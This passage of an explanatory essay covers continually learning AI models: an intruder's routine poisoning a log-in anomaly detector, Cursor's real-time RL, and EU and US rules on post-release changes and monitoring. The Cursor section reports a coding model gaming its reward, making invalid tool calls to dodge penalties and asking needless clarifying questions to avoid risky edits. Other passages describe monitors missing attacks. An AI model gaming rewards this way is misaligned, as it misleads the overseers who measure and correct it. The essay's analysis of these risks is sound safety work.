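Restoring the previous version may not solve the problem. If analysts discover that an intruder has been active for three months, the last three monthly versions may all have learned the intruder's routine. The company can score imitations of that routine with every stored version and restore the latest one that still flags them. It must then remove the intruder's events from the training data, or the next candidate would learn the routine again.

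### What deployed systems show

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and took it offline within a day, after users led it to post racist and other abusive messages. Some of these came from a feature that repeated whatever users typed, so it isn't clear how much of the failure came from learning. Tay's failure was easier to reverse than the log-in model's would be, because everyone could see the offensive posts. When a density model learns an intruder's routine, the only sign is that it stops raising alarms about the intruder.

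A model can also get worse if it is not updated. In *Temporal Quality Degradation in AI Models* (2022), Vela and colleagues tested four types of model on 32 datasets from healthcare, transport, finance and weather. Performance declined over time in 91% of the 128 pairs of model and dataset. These models made supervised predictions and did not keep learning after training, so the result is a reason to update a model but provides no evidence that updates are safe.

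A recent product updates much faster than the company would. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software firm Cursor trains its coding model on its users' responses. The system turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, and runs tests for serious regressions. If the new version passes, Cursor releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

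In a comparison on live users, people kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. But the model also learned two unwanted habits during training. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to avoid penalties by making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Later, the model began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

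The log-in model only predicts events, so it can't earn a reward by changing what it does. It can still have a related fault if the admission rule leaves a kind of event out of training, because the log loss then no longer directly penalises wrong probabilities for those events. The company therefore has to include them in its acceptance test.

### Rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act allows high-risk systems to keep learning after release. Article 15(4), as reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, requires providers to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take measures against any such feedback loops. An alarm creates such a loop when its output determines which data its own model learns from.

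Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system. Changes that the system learns do not count as substantial modifications if the provider had already determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the provider must also have assessed those changes at that time.

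The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 15, which will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under EU safety laws. The regulation did not change or postpone Article 43(4). But a conformity assessment checks the postponed requirements, so the exception in Article 43(4) will matter in practice only from the same dates.

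The rules will generally apply to systems in use before those dates only if their design later changes significantly. The provision does not specify whether months of learning could count as such a change. The Commission must also publish guidance by 2 September 2027 on plans for monitoring systems after release.

Whether the log-in model would count as high-risk depends on its purpose. The rules would be more likely to apply if the company used the scores to evaluate employees than if it used them only to find intruders.

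CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis from a Brussels research centre, notes that providers can choose how broadly to define their planned changes. A broad plan leads to fewer new assessments. Learned changes must still stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. The analysis suggests that regulators define measurable thresholds where they can.

It also gives an example of an approved update that causes harm elsewhere. A hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery, and a second system uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alert on the ward. The first system's provider recalibrates the score on newer patients, as its plan allows. The second system has not changed, but the scores it receives now mean something different, so its alerts may become less reliable. An approved update to the log-in model could disrupt another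 of the company's programs in the same way if that program blocked accounts above a certain anomaly score.

### Guidance in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar approach for medical devices. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that, before release, a manufacturer describe the changes it plans, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they may have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

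Under the December 2024 version of the guidance, the plan's protocol should cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, according to FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025). The manufacturer should also state whether each change will be made automatically or manually, when, and how many of the devices in use will receive it.

The guidance doesn't apply to log-in monitoring, but the company could organise its records the same way. It would list the training events and the admission rule that selected them under data management, and the starting version and settings under retraining. The evaluation record would contain the limits, the date they were set, and every result, including those of rejected candidates. The update record would name the person who approved the release and the version to return to.

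Official guidance on monitoring after release is less developed, so an operator still has to choose its own limits and triggers. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three workshops and a literature review to describe gaps and open questions. It quotes practitioners who repeatedly asked for guidance on methods. According to a summary by the consultancy iason, the difficulties include detecting drift, collecting reliable labels and understanding feedback loops between people and AI.

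### Does a test before release still mean anything?

A 2026 column in Mint, an Indian newspaper, argues that testing before release will mean little for models that keep learning. If a model's weights keep changing, a test shows only what the model could do on the day it was tested. The model may later gain dangerous abilities or lose its safeguards. Rules that use a model's size or training computation to judge its risk would not account for these changes either.

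The objection is strongest against a model that updates after every event. If the company tests such a model at midnight, a different model is in service by noon. With monthly releases, the weights stay fixed between tests, so the company can test exactly the model it uses. Analysts have to review about 100 alarms to test each candidate. They could not do this every five hours, so the company should update no more often than they can complete the tests.

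If the company needs continuous updates, it can test the update procedure instead of a single version. It would replay old logs with staged attacks in them, let the model learn as it would in service, and measure how far its detection rate falls. A cap on total movement from the frozen snapshot would then limit how much the live model could differ from the tested one, though neither measure covers attacks that were not staged.

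Another reply is to keep monitoring the model after release. A recital of the AI Act (reproduced in *CHAPTER IX*, from the law firm Hannes Snellman) describes this as key to managing the risks of systems that continue to learn. But the two campaigns that raised no alarm in Sandoval and Topcu's tests show that a monitor can miss a change, especially after someone has reset its baseline for normal behaviour.

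The column proposes strict liability, under which the operator who deploys a continually learning model would pay for any harm, whatever precautions they had taken. Developers would be responsible only for building safeguards that survive further learning. Strict liability would give operators a reason to test carefully, but it wouldn't help them find faults. The log-in company trains and uses its own model, so it would have both responsibilities.

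Freezing the model only partly answers the objection, because its test results still go out of date as the behaviour around it changes. The company can make every approval expire after a set period, such as 30 days, whether the model is frozen or still learning. It has to repeat the tests when an approval expires or when the frozen snapshot no longer fits the stream, even if nobody has changed the model.
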